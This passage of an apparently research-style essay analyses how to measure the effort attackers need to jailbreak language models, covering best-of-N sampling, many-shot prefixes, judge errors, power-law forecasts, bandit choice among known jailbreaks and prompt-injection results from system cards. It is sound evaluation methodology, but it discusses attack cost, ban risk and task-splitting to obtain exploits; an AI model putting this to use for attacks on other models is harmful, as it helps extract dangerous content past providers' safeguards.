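Hughes and colleagues do not give the length of the prefix. Suppose a plain attempt uses 300 tokens, 100 for the request and 200 for the response. A combined attempt could then use at most about 6,600 tokens, which leaves 63 for each of the 100 examples. The real examples were probably longer, since the researchers' filter rejected any response of 50 words or fewer, and two of the three examples they print are well over 100 words long.

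The next table assumes 200 tokens per example, 0.3 cents for a plain attempt, $3 per million tokens for reading the prefix, and a 0.1% chance of a ban per attempt.

| Measure | Plain attack, 6,000 attempts | With prefix, 274 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 1.8 million | 5.6 million |
| Money | $18.00 | $17.26 |
| Expected bans | 6 | 0.3 |

On these assumptions, the combined attack uses three times as many tokens and costs about the same, but carries much less risk of a ban. The provider would probably notice a long prompt full of harmful examples more readily than a badly typed question, which would reduce that last advantage.

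Preparation pays for itself only when the saving per request, multiplied by the number of requests, exceeds P. Here the saving is 74 cents, so an attacker who spent $100 on preparation would need about 135 requests to recover it.

The table also counts the full limit of attempts for every request, although an attacker who stops at the first success makes fewer. Interpolating between the published success rates gives an average of about 1,900 attempts per request for the plain attack with a limit of 6,000. The average for the combined attack is unknown, so the true break-even ratio may not be 22.

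A short prefix can reduce the total number of tokens as well as the number of attempts. The text prefix that Hughes and colleagues print for Gemini 1.5 Flash is one paragraph, or roughly 150 tokens. If the GPT-4o prefix was about as long, each attempt with it used 1.5 times as many tokens, and the 40-fold reduction in attempts was still a 27-fold reduction in tokens.

Reusing a prompt can also lower the cost of an attempt, because a server that has processed a prompt once can generate more responses without processing it again. Biroli calculated that an attacker who pays for computation should therefore sample a handful of responses to each variation, and more when prompts are expensive to process. If every response costs the same as a new variation, one response per variation is best. The many-shot attack shuffles and alters its long prefix on every attempt, so it loses this saving, which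 would be largest for long prompts.

### Longer prompts or more attempts

An attacker with a fixed number of tokens can make many short attempts or a few long ones. Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared these options in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*. Their attack adds a long, harmless passage to the request instead of harmful examples. A language model writes the passage on the same subject as the request. On 80 HarmBench requests, the added text raised the success rate from 23.7% to 58.8% on Llama 3.1 8B, from 23.7% to 42.5% on Qwen2.5 7B, and from 23% to 29% on Gemini 2.0 Flash.

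For a budget of B tokens and an added passage of L tokens, they set the number of attempts at

N = B/(100 + L)

where 100 is the typical length of a request. They estimated each request's success probability p from 100 runs, put it into 1 − (1 − p)^N and averaged over the requests.

| Budget in tokens | Best length of added text | Attempts at that length | Attempts with no added text |
|---|---|---|---|
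| 10,000 | 1,000 | 9 | 100 |
| 50,000 | 10,000 | 5 | 500 |

With five times the budget, the best plan was to make fewer attempts and use the whole budget on longer prompts. At every budget tested, adding some text to the prompt worked better than only repeating attempts.

Two features of the calculation favour long prompts. A request with no successes in 100 runs gets an estimated p of zero and counts as unbreakable, which understates the chance of success much more for a plan with 500 attempts than for a plan with five. The short attempts also seem to have repeated the request unaltered, whereas random alterations did 3.5 to 22 times as well as plain repetition in tests by Hughes and colleagues. However, the formula favours short prompts by counting only the tokens in the prompt. Including a 200-token response would triple the token count of a short attempt but barely change that of a long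 one.

Shah and colleagues also leave out the cost of writing the passage, which they call a one-time expense that a small, cheap model can handle. But their software builds each passage from keywords in the request, so every new request needs a new passage. R is therefore 1 in the cost formula, and the attacker pays for preparation every time. The experiment is good evidence that length can be worth paying for, but not of how much it saves compared with a best-of-N attack that uses random alterations.

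They also argue that harmless text is harder for an input filter to detect than harmful examples. This is plausible, but they did not test it against a filter.

### Comparing attacks by computation

Token counts miss work that happens outside the target model's prompts and responses, such as calculating gradients or running a second model that writes the attack. A count of floating-point operations, or FLOPs, can include all of it. (A model performs roughly two such operations per parameter for each token it processes.)

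Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, placed four families of attack on one FLOPs axis: optimization of the text, rewriting by a language model, selection among samples, and genetic search. They fitted each curve of success against computation with a saturating exponential, which rises quickly and then levels off. A common form is

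success = S·(1 − e^(−C/τ))

where C is the computation spent, S is the ceiling and τ sets how quickly the curve approaches it. Attacks based on prompting tended to need the least computation. To find out why, Wang and colleagues started both kinds of attack from the same state and found that rewriting by a language model improved the prompt more effectively than optimization did. Requests for misinformation were generally easier to break than other kinds, so a fair comparison also needs the same mix of requests.

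In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) found the opposite ranking. They also counted FLOPs, but they required the attack text to resemble ordinary writing, measured by how common its pairs of neighbouring tokens are. Under this rule, a random-search attack succeeded on an average of 82% of requests across ten open models, GCG on 24% and the rewriting attack PAIR on 13%. Without the rule, the rates were 89%, 28% and 13%, so the rule does not explain why the rankings differ.

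The choice of attacks may explain it. The random search starts from a ready-made template, and its FLOP count probably leaves out the work of designing that template. The search also uses the target's token probabilities, which an ordinary customer may not be able to see. "Optimization" and "prompting" each cover attacks of very different strength, so one strong or weak example can determine which family looks more efficient.

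Boreiko and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with a list of ready-made jailbreaks would be counted as using no computation. They argue that providers are likely to block such prompts once they are known. Until a jailbreak is blocked, the computation needed to discover it measures only the first attacker's effort, because later attackers can reuse it with almost no computation.

Limiting the number of responses an attack can use can reverse how two attacks rank. Nguyen and colleagues tested two attacks on the open model Vicuna. One placed the request in a layered fictional scenario, took a single response, and succeeded on 32% of requests. The other repeatedly rewrote the request, used up to 25 responses, and succeeded on 64%. When both could use at most five responses, the fictional scenario succeeded on 66% and rewriting on 16%. The new limit also cut the rewriting attack's starting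 points from five to one, which may explain part of the reversal.

### How false positives accumulate

If a judge wrongly flags a harmless response with probability f, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in N attempts is

1 − (1 − f)^N

The table shows how many requests that the attack never broke would nevertheless count as broken.

| False-positive rate per attempt | After 100 attempts | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
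|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A judge that correctly labels 99.9% of harmless responses would pass most accuracy checks, but after 1,000 attempts per request it would have wrongly counted 63% of the unbroken requests as successes. If the attack had really broken 60% of the requests by then, the measured success rate would be 85%.

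Hughes and colleagues guarded against this by manually reviewing every flagged output, and they also filtered out responses in which the model tried to decode the misspelled request instead of answering it. But human reviewers still have to decide what counts as a success. Cygnet, a protected model from the company Gray Swan, interrupts itself when it detects harmful output. After the researchers tuned the instructions that accompanied each request, the attack succeeded on 67% of requests, and 90% of the responses that the judge flagged contained an interruption notice. The researchers counted these responses as successes because harmful information appeared before the notice. The reported rate would have been lower if they had required a complete answer.

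### How far judges disagree

Nguyen and colleagues applied three automated judges to eight attacks on three small open models. The first judge counted any response without a refusal phrase as a success. The second was a classifier trained on human preferences. The third was the language model Qwen3 30B, which scored how specific and convincing each answer was.

The disagreement was greatest for an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. It succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) according to the phrase search, 94 (62.7%) according to the classifier and 4 (2.7%) according to Qwen3. It ranked first of the eight attacks by the first two measures and last by the third. On Vicuna, 31 of the 50 responses chosen for the classifier only translated the request back into English.

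No judge was always the strictest. The classifier found no successes at all for the fictional-scenario attack, while Qwen3 found 37.3%.

Repeating unaltered requests to Llama 2 widened the gap between the three judges' results. The success rate was 0% under all three after one response, but after 100 responses it was 100% under the phrase search, 80% under the classifier and 50% under Qwen3. One of the researchers read the responses informally and estimated the rate at about 42%. This suggests Qwen3 was the most accurate of the three here, although nobody checked its verdicts against a formal set of human labels.

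Biroli checked the two judges by labelling 500 responses from Qwen2.5 3B without seeing their verdicts. He confirmed 14% of Granite Guardian's flags, 79% of the HarmBench classifier's, and 88% of the responses that both had flagged.

The HarmBench classifier, the more precise judge, also missed more. It flagged only 30% of the harmful responses that at least one judge caught, while Granite Guardian flagged 85%. Biroli also found 3 harmful responses among 96 that neither judge had flagged. At that rate, the 3.8 million unflagged responses in the full run would include about 120,000 harmful ones, compared with roughly 29,000 among those flagged. The estimate rests on only three responses, so the number could be anywhere from 40,000 to 340,000. Biroli counted partial and degraded answers as harmful, so many of these would be of little use to an attacker. Still, relying on the HarmBench classifier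 could badly understate how often a model provides at least some harmful information.

Error rates also vary between models and requests. Biroli fitted a false-positive rate for Granite Guardian, assumed to be the same for every request, and got 0.3% on Qwen2.5 3B and 0.01% on Qwen2.5 7B. At those rates, Granite Guardian would falsely flag 95% and 10% of unbroken requests at least once in 1,000 attempts. The hand labels imply a much higher rate on the 3B model, where nearly 4% of all responses were falsely flagged. The fit can detect only errors that affect all requests equally, so it cannot replace reading responses.

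### What a jailbroken model can still do

A response can comply with a request and still be wrong. Shah and colleagues saw signs of this on Mistral 7B, where adding harmless text made refusals rarer but lowered the rate of harmful answers from 58% to 54.5%. They suggest the long prompt reduced the model's ability to do the task.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* measured this loss on Claude models. The researchers, from Anthropic, applied 28 jailbreaks to multiple-choice questions from five sets of science problems, mostly in biology, and compared the scores with the same models' scores without a jailbreak. For each jailbreak and question set, they tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best result, as a determined attacker might.

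When jailbroken, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score, while Claude Opus 4.6 at its maximum reasoning setting lost 7.7%. The strongest automated attack reduced the Opus score by only 2%. Scores fell more on questions that needed more reasoning than on questions that mainly tested recall, with average losses of 21.8% on the set that relied most on reasoning and 12.0% on the set that relied least. The researchers advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a capable model much less useful.

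Exam questions are an imperfect stand-in for a long harmful project. In a preliminary test on a task that required the model to act over many steps, a selection of the jailbreaks cut the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 trained only to be helpful by an average of 40%. This may be because small errors add up over a long task, but the researchers did not test that explanation.

Reduced accuracy in a jailbroken model's answers is harder for an attacker to overcome than refusals. An attacker who gets a refusal knows to try again, but one who lacks the expertise to check a confidently worded wrong answer will mistake it for a success and stop. More attempts help only if the attacker can recognise a correct answer.

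### Which errors change the gain from composition

A judge that catches a share t of harmful responses and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones will flag an attempt with probability

t·p + f·(1 − p)

For a single hard request, the sample efficiency gain is roughly the combined attack's chance of success per attempt divided by the plain attack's. If the plain attack succeeds on 0.01% of attempts and the true gain is 28, the combined attack succeeds on 0.28%.

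| The judge's errors | True gain | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Misses half of the harmful responses from both attacks | 28 | 28 |
| Misses half of the harmful responses from the plain attack only | 28 | 56 |
| Flags 0.1% of the harmless responses from both attacks | 28 | 3.5 |
| Flags 0.1% of harmless responses from the plain attack and 1% from the combined attack | 1 | 9 |

Missed successes cancel out in the comparison if they are equally common under both attacks. Equally common false positives hide most of the difference between the attacks, because they add the same share of false successes to both. If the error rate depends on the attack, the errors can inflate the measured gain or make one appear where there is none.

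Such differences might be expected because random alterations tend to produce garbled responses, which a judge may misread. The many-shot examples were in plain English because Hughes and colleagues had cleaned them up with GPT-4o mini. If the target model copied that style, a judge would have recognised harmful answers more easily under the combined attack, and the measured gain would be too high.

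Stopping a run when the judge first flags a success inflates the measured gain from combining methods, even if people later correct the judge. The attempts lost after a false flag matter most for the plain attack, which needs thousands more attempts than the combined one. Its final success rate is then too low, so the combined attack can match it more easily. Hughes and colleagues suggest continuing each run from the point where a false flag stopped it, which would remove this bias.

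Ignoring preparation and prompt length overstates how much total effort an attacker saves by combining methods. A uniform change in token prices doesn't affect the relative gain, because it changes the cost of the combined and single-method attacks by the same proportion.

The quality of the answers can also affect the gain. If the same share of each attack's successes is useful, a stricter standard lowers both success curves but may not change the gain. Zhang and colleagues found roughly equal shares with and without the SAGE defence on two models. But the study of jailbroken Claude models found that jailbreaks which added more text generally caused larger losses of accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.69. If a long prefix reduced the share of correct answers by a third, as the average jailbreak did on Haiku 4.5, and the plain attack didn't reduce it at all, a 28-fold gain in harmful answers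 would be about a 19-fold gain in correct ones. With the average loss on Opus 4.6, it would be about 26-fold.

Testers can measure most of these differences by having people label a random sample of responses from each attack, without telling them which attack produced each response. The sample should include responses that the judge passed as harmless, because testers cannot find the harmful responses it missed by checking only the ones it flagged.

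## What a fitted power law says about attacker effort

The plain best-of-N attack that Hughes and colleagues ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on 74% of requests within 6,000 attempts each. The result shows that 6,000 attempts are enough to reach this success rate, but an attacker with a better method may need far fewer. The same caution applies to any number of attempts read from a fitted power law.

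### An upper limit on the effort needed

For a given model, set of requests and judge, let N_m(s) be the number of attempts per request that method m needs to reach success rate s. The best attacker uses whichever method needs the fewest, so

N_best(s) ≤ N_m(s) for every method m

Each method that testers try therefore puts an upper limit on the effort an attacker needs. Trying another method can only lower that limit. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the many-shot prefix lowered it from 6,000 attempts to 218. For image attacks on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a prefix lowered it from 6,000 to 3. The new figures are also upper limits, because someone may find a better method.

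Developers would rather have a lower limit, meaning a minimum number of attempts that every attacker needs. Testing particular attacks can't establish one, because the limit must also hold for methods nobody has tried. If skilled people search for a long time without finding an attack that needs fewer attempts, that is evidence, but not proof, that none exists.

Even the upper limit assumes that the attacker already has the method and can make all the attempts without losing access. The limit also applies to a share of the requests, so someone who wants an answer to one of the 41 requests that still failed after 6,000 attempts may need many more. Because Hughes and colleagues used only 159 requests, the 95% interval around their 74% success rate runs from roughly 67% to 81%.

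Beyond the last measured attempt, a fitted curve gives only a forecast. The method will need more attempts than the curve predicts if some of the remaining requests can never succeed, and fewer if the exponent rises, as Biroli found. Feng and colleagues tested such forecasts by using 200 attempts per request to predict how many would bring the success rate to 95%. In the three cases they report, they predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. Those are good forecasts, but none extended beyond about two and a half times the attempts already made.

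### The best attack changes with the budget

The attack that works best with one attempt may work worst with a thousand. On GPT-4.1 mini, ADV-LLM started ahead of random text augmentation but had fallen behind it by the 15th attempt. The table also includes Jailbreak-R1, the third attack that Feng and colleagues tested. All results use the HarmBench classifier as judge.

| Attempts | ADV-LLM | Text augmentation | Jailbreak-R1 |
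|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 67% | 83% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 75% | 93% | over 99.9% |

Jailbreak-R1 reached 93% after 50 attempts. A tester who knew only the augmentation curve would have estimated that reaching 93% takes 1,000 attempts, 20 times as many as Jailbreak-R1 needed.

The error grows at higher success rates. Jailbreak-R1 reached 98.8% in 200 attempts. To match that, augmentation would need about 140,000 attempts if its fitted exponent of 0.37 held, or about 37,000 with the steeper exponent it showed between 200 and 1,000 attempts (0.51). The two forecasts differ almost fourfold, and both are at least 180 times the number of attempts Jailbreak-R1 needed.

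A tester also can't use one standard attack for all models. On Llama 3.1 8B, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, ADV-LLM broke 96% of requests in 50 attempts, while augmentation and Jailbreak-R1 reached only 88% and 93% in 1,000. On the other model, ADV-LLM was the weakest of the three over a long attack.

An estimate of attacker effort should therefore use the highest success rate that any method reaches at each budget. That curve need not be a power law, even if every method follows one. Suppose the failure rate, meaning the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts, is 0.6·N^(−0.15) for method A and 0.9·N^(−0.4) for method B. A is better for the first five attempts, and B is better after that. After 1,000 attempts, the failure rate is 21% for A and 6% for B. Someone who chose A based on the first few attempts and extrapolated its curve to 1,000 would overestimate the lowest achievable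 failure rate almost fourfold.

The error is always in this direction when the methods follow power laws. Each law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, and a method that starts out worse can overtake another only if its line is steeper. The curve formed by taking the lowest line at each point can therefore only bend downwards. The set of methods should also include mixtures, since splitting the attempts between two methods that break different requests can work better than using either one alone.

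### Learning which known jailbreak to use

To use the best method, an attacker first has to find out which one it is. In *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026) tested whether someone without expertise could do this by trial and error. They collected 70 known jailbreaks and treated the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. For each request, the software tries one jailbreak and records whether it worked. It then picks the successful ones more often.

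The researchers trained the software on 9,036 requests, with one attempt at each, then tested it on 1,239 new ones. They repeated this on 15 open models with up to 120 billion parameters. Compared with picking jailbreaks at random, a bandit method called Thompson sampling raised the success rate by 37%, and another, EXP3, raised it by 27%. Other averages in the paper suggest that these are percentage points and that random choice succeeded about half the time. The models answered 44% of the requests without any jailbreak, so having many jailbreaks helps an attacker little if they choose among them at random.

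Learning which jailbreaks work mattered most on models with unusual weaknesses. The jailbreak that did best on average succeeded on 73% of requests across the 15 models but only 6% on gpt-oss-20b. Using Thompson sampling, the attacker found others that worked on that model and reached 49%. When the attacker could try five different jailbreaks on each request, the average success rate rose to as much as 97%. The researchers removed randomness from the models' responses, so this increase came from using different jailbreaks, not from resampling.

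The practice phase used about 9,000 attempts, or about seven per test request, so making five tries at a request takes about 12 attempts in total. An attacker with a single request would have to make all 9,000 practice attempts for it. The bandit methods were much less successful without practice, but practising on a similar model can work nearly as well as practising on the target. EXP3 reached 87% on Gemma 3 27B after practising only on the 12-billion-parameter version, two points less than with practice on the target itself. After practising on Llama 3.1 8B, however, it reached only 21% on Grok, a commercial model.

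Attackers may not need a bandit method. With the same 9,000 attempts, they could try every jailbreak on 129 requests and keep the one that succeeded most often. Shukla and colleagues reject this strategy because, on one ordering of the practice requests, it chose a jailbreak that later succeeded only 5.1% of the time, while Thompson sampling reached 67.2%. But they had looked for a misleading order. If the attacker shuffled the requests, 129 would usually be enough to estimate each jailbreak's success rate to within about eight percentage points, which would rule out such a bad choice. The experiment shows that learning from practice requests works better than guessing, but it is weaker evidence that the learning method has to be sophisticated.

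*False Floors* (2026) also estimates how much an attacker gains from knowing the target. An attacker who chose one known template for a whole group of models succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 81% for one who chose a template for each model. The size of the gain depends on how the results are weighted, and choosing a template for each model lowered success on GPT-4o.

### What a law for one method is good for

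A power law fitted to a single attack is still useful for comparing defences, provided the attack stays the same. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) includes such a comparison for prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in a web page. The attacker could revise the instructions up to 64 times for each of 1,024 tasks. The target was an agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, tested with and without a detector that screened each page.

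| Attempts | No detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 79% | 60% |
| 64 | 94% | 84% |

The detector blocked 95% of the original pages, but it mainly delayed an attacker who kept revising. By interpolation, the guarded attacker needed about 35 attempts to reach 79%, roughly four times as many as without the detector.

The measure applies only to the attack tested. SAGE held up better than Llama Guard 3 against random alterations but much worse against a fixed code-completion prompt. The type of defence isn't enough to decide which attack to test, either. Zhang and colleagues ran both attacks against two classifiers on three models. Random alterations kept a clearly larger share of their undefended success than the code-completion prompt did in only four of the six cases.

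A power law fitted to a single attack method can also forecast that method's success rate after more attempts, which helps a provider that already sees the attack in its traffic. Users don't make equal numbers of attempts at each request, so Feng and colleagues tested their forecasting method on uneven data, with an average of 50 attempts per request. On GPT-4.1 mini with the HarmBench classifier, they forecast the success rate after 200 attempts to within 0.3 points for ADV-LLM, 1.1 for Jailbreak-R1 and 5.0 for text augmentation. Real users also switch between attack methods, which this test did not include.

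A third use is to describe attackers who know only one method, such as people who retype a refused request until it works. Many attackers may be like this, but the bandit results are a reason not to assume so, since a person with a list of published jailbreaks and simple software can do nearly as well as the best method on the list without understanding why any of them works.

### Whether a safety margin would repair the estimate

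A developer could measure how many attempts plain best-of-N sampling needs and divide that number by a margin based on past gains from composition. In the nine comparisons by Hughes and colleagues, composition reduced the number of attempts by a factor of between 17 and 2,000. A margin of 28, the gain with text on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, would have been too small in five of the other eight cases. A margin of 2,000 would have covered all nine, but it reduces 6,000 attempts to three, implying that the model offers almost no protection.

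The same margin can be tested on success rates. If composition makes each attempt as effective as 28 plain ones, 6,000 combined attempts should reach the same success rate as 168,000 plain attempts. The table shows the predicted rates for the other three text models, calculated by extending each plain curve to 168,000 attempts with its average exponent between 250 and 6,000 attempts.

| Model | Plain attack, 6,000 attempts | Forecast with a margin of 28 | Measured with prefix |
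|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 96% | 97% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 63% | 57% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 58% | 76% | 94% |

The margin works well for GPT-4o and is slightly too cautious for Gemini 1.5 Pro. It fails badly for Gemini 1.5 Flash, predicting that 38 of the 159 requests would survive when only 10 did. These models all came from the same year and the prefixes all came from the same researchers, so the margin would probably do worse on a new model or a new kind of attack.

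Sometimes the plain attack succeeds too rarely for the developer to calculate an exact gain. Against SAGE on Llama 3.1 8B, 100 random alterations broke 3% of requests, while a single attempt with the code prompt succeeded 4.7% of the time, so the gain at that level is more than 100. On Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, random alterations broke no requests, so the gain can't be measured, although the code prompt still broke some.

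A margin is better than none, and it could help evaluators decide which models to test further. It can't replace trying the combined attack, which may take only a few hundred attempts per request.

### How developers report repeated attempts

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports results by number of attempts, mostly for prompt injection. One set comes from a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan developed with AI developers and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The benchmark contains 1,804 attacks that people wrote in public competitions and that worked on several models.

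| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Among other developers' models, the most robust reached 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most reached between 24% and 53%. The attacks are fixed and not adapted to the model under test. Anthropic itself warns that fixed collections can give a false sense of security.

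For a harder test, Gray Swan trained an automated attacker called Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then used it to make 200 attempts per scenario on newer models. Gray Swan later trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. The table shows the results of both versions against models with extended thinking and without the special safeguards against prompt injection.

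| Model | Older Shade, attempts | Older Shade, scenarios | Stronger Shade, attempts | Stronger Shade, scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 31 of 40 | 56.9% | 38 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 31 of 40 | 86.9% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 27 of 40 | 90.9% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.5% | 36 of 40 |

On Opus 5, the older attacker broke 68% of the scenarios in 200 attempts, while the stronger one succeeded on 91% of single attempts. Any estimate of attacker effort fitted to the older results, however carefully, would have been at least 200 times too high. Opus 5 was more robust than Fable 5.1 against the older attacker but less robust against the stronger one.

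Part of that reversal comes from Anthropic's safeguards. When a classifier detects a possible cyberattack, the older Opus 4.8 answers in place of Fable 5.1. All of the stronger attacker's successes against Fable 5.1 came from Opus 4.8's responses, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The results therefore describe the product customers use more than they describe Fable 5.1 itself. Anthropic also calls the test highly permissive, because the attacker trained on the same 40 scenarios and few real attackers could make 200 attempts unnoticed.

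Anthropic's jailbreak tests use adaptive attackers, but they don't produce a comparable curve. In one test, a model without safety training may call the target 400 times, learn which calls the safeguards blocked, and return to an earlier point to try something else. In another, the company Trajectory Labs sent more than 6,500 requests to Fable 5.1 over about 74 hours without getting a working exploit from it alone. In four sessions, testers got a working exploit by splitting the task into permitted pieces and using a weaker model to supply the critical steps. Counting attempts on a single request would miss this form of composition. For plainly harmful requests sent once, Anthropic gives only an overall rate of harmless responses, which was 94.7% for the model without a system prompt and 99.5% in its chat product.

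Earlier in 2026, VentureBeat reported figures from the Claude Opus 4.6 system card on prompt injection attacks against the model while it operated a computer through its graphical interface. The attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts, or 57.1% within 200 with safeguards. The last two percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14 scenarios, and Anthropic used 14 scenarios for a similar test in September. With so few scenarios, the 95% intervals run from 49% to 95% and from 29% to 82%. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Anthropic's later system card for the 5.2 models, which also has a section on prompt injection.

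Even when a report counts attempts, its average can mislead if it leaves out failed attacks. *AgentRedBench* (2026) gave an adaptive attacker five attempts at each of 215 scenarios on eight models. Successful attacks took a median of one attempt and an average of 1.67, but the attacker succeeded in only 1,017 of the 1,720 combinations of model and scenario. *BrowseSafe++* counts each failed attack as 64 attempts, the most it allows. Counting each *AgentRedBench* failure as five attempts in the same way raises the average to about three.

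Hours of expert work are another measure of effort. Davies reports that the time to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours, including the time experts spent choosing, adapting and combining methods. These times are also upper limits, because a better expert or a published jailbreak could reduce them.

### What a defensible report contains

To estimate how many attempts a capable attacker needs, testers have to include combined attacks and at least one attacker who adapts to the target's responses. They should choose the best method on one set of requests and measure its success rate on another. Otherwise the method that scores highest among many will have done so partly by luck, and its measured success rate will be too high.

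Several budgets cost little more to report than one. If a tester makes M attempts at a request and k of them succeed, the chance that a random selection of N attempts contains at least one success is

1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 2 successes in 100 attempts, for example, the chance of a success within 10 attempts is 19%. Averaging over the requests gives the success rate at every budget up to M. For this to work, the tester has to make all M attempts instead of stopping at the first success. Stopping early also lets the first judge decide which responses exist for a second judge to check, as Nguyen and colleagues point out.

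Intervals matter more for numbers of attempts than for success rates. For a forecast, Feng and colleagues suggest the range

1 − (1 − ASR@n)·(n/N)^(α ± 1.96·SE)

where n is the number of attempts made per request and SE is the standard error of the fitted exponent α. Suppose 100 attempts break 60% of requests, α is 0.4 and its standard error is 0.04. The forecast for 1,000 attempts is 84%, with a range of 81% to 87%, which looks precise. But the number of attempts needed to reach 95% ranges from about 7,700 to 64,000. Even that is too narrow, because the formula treats the 60% as exact and assumes that the power law holds.

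Measured results need intervals too. Zhang and colleagues repeatedly resampled both the requests and the attempts to see how much their results could vary. They broke 67 of 100 requests (95% interval 51 to 70) and got operationally useful answers to 24 (95% interval 13 to 28).

Judge validation should use responses from the attacks under test. Zhang and colleagues checked their judge against 100 human labels, but none of the labelled responses came from best-of-N sampling. On 310,000 responses, that judge and a safety classifier agreed 88% of the time, but the median chance-adjusted agreement was only 0.41, where 1 is perfect.

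A judge can also refuse to grade. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports 197 such refusals under its most fluent attack, 152 of them for responses that turned out to be successful attacks. Counting refusals as failures would have lowered the measured success rate by 7 to 9 points for each defence. A judge that refuses to grade harmful text will tend to refuse when the attack has worked, so testers need to grade these responses by hand or with another judge.

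A reported result should include the attacker's limits, such as the number of attempts, any practice on the test scenarios, access to the target's responses, preparation effort, and whether the provider could ban the account. For the prefix attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a defensible statement would be that an attacker with this 100-example prefix, facing no risk of a ban, succeeded on 74% of 159 HarmBench requests within 218 attempts each, according to human-checked grading. It would be wrong to say that attackers need 218 attempts, for the same reason that it was wrong to say they need 6,000.
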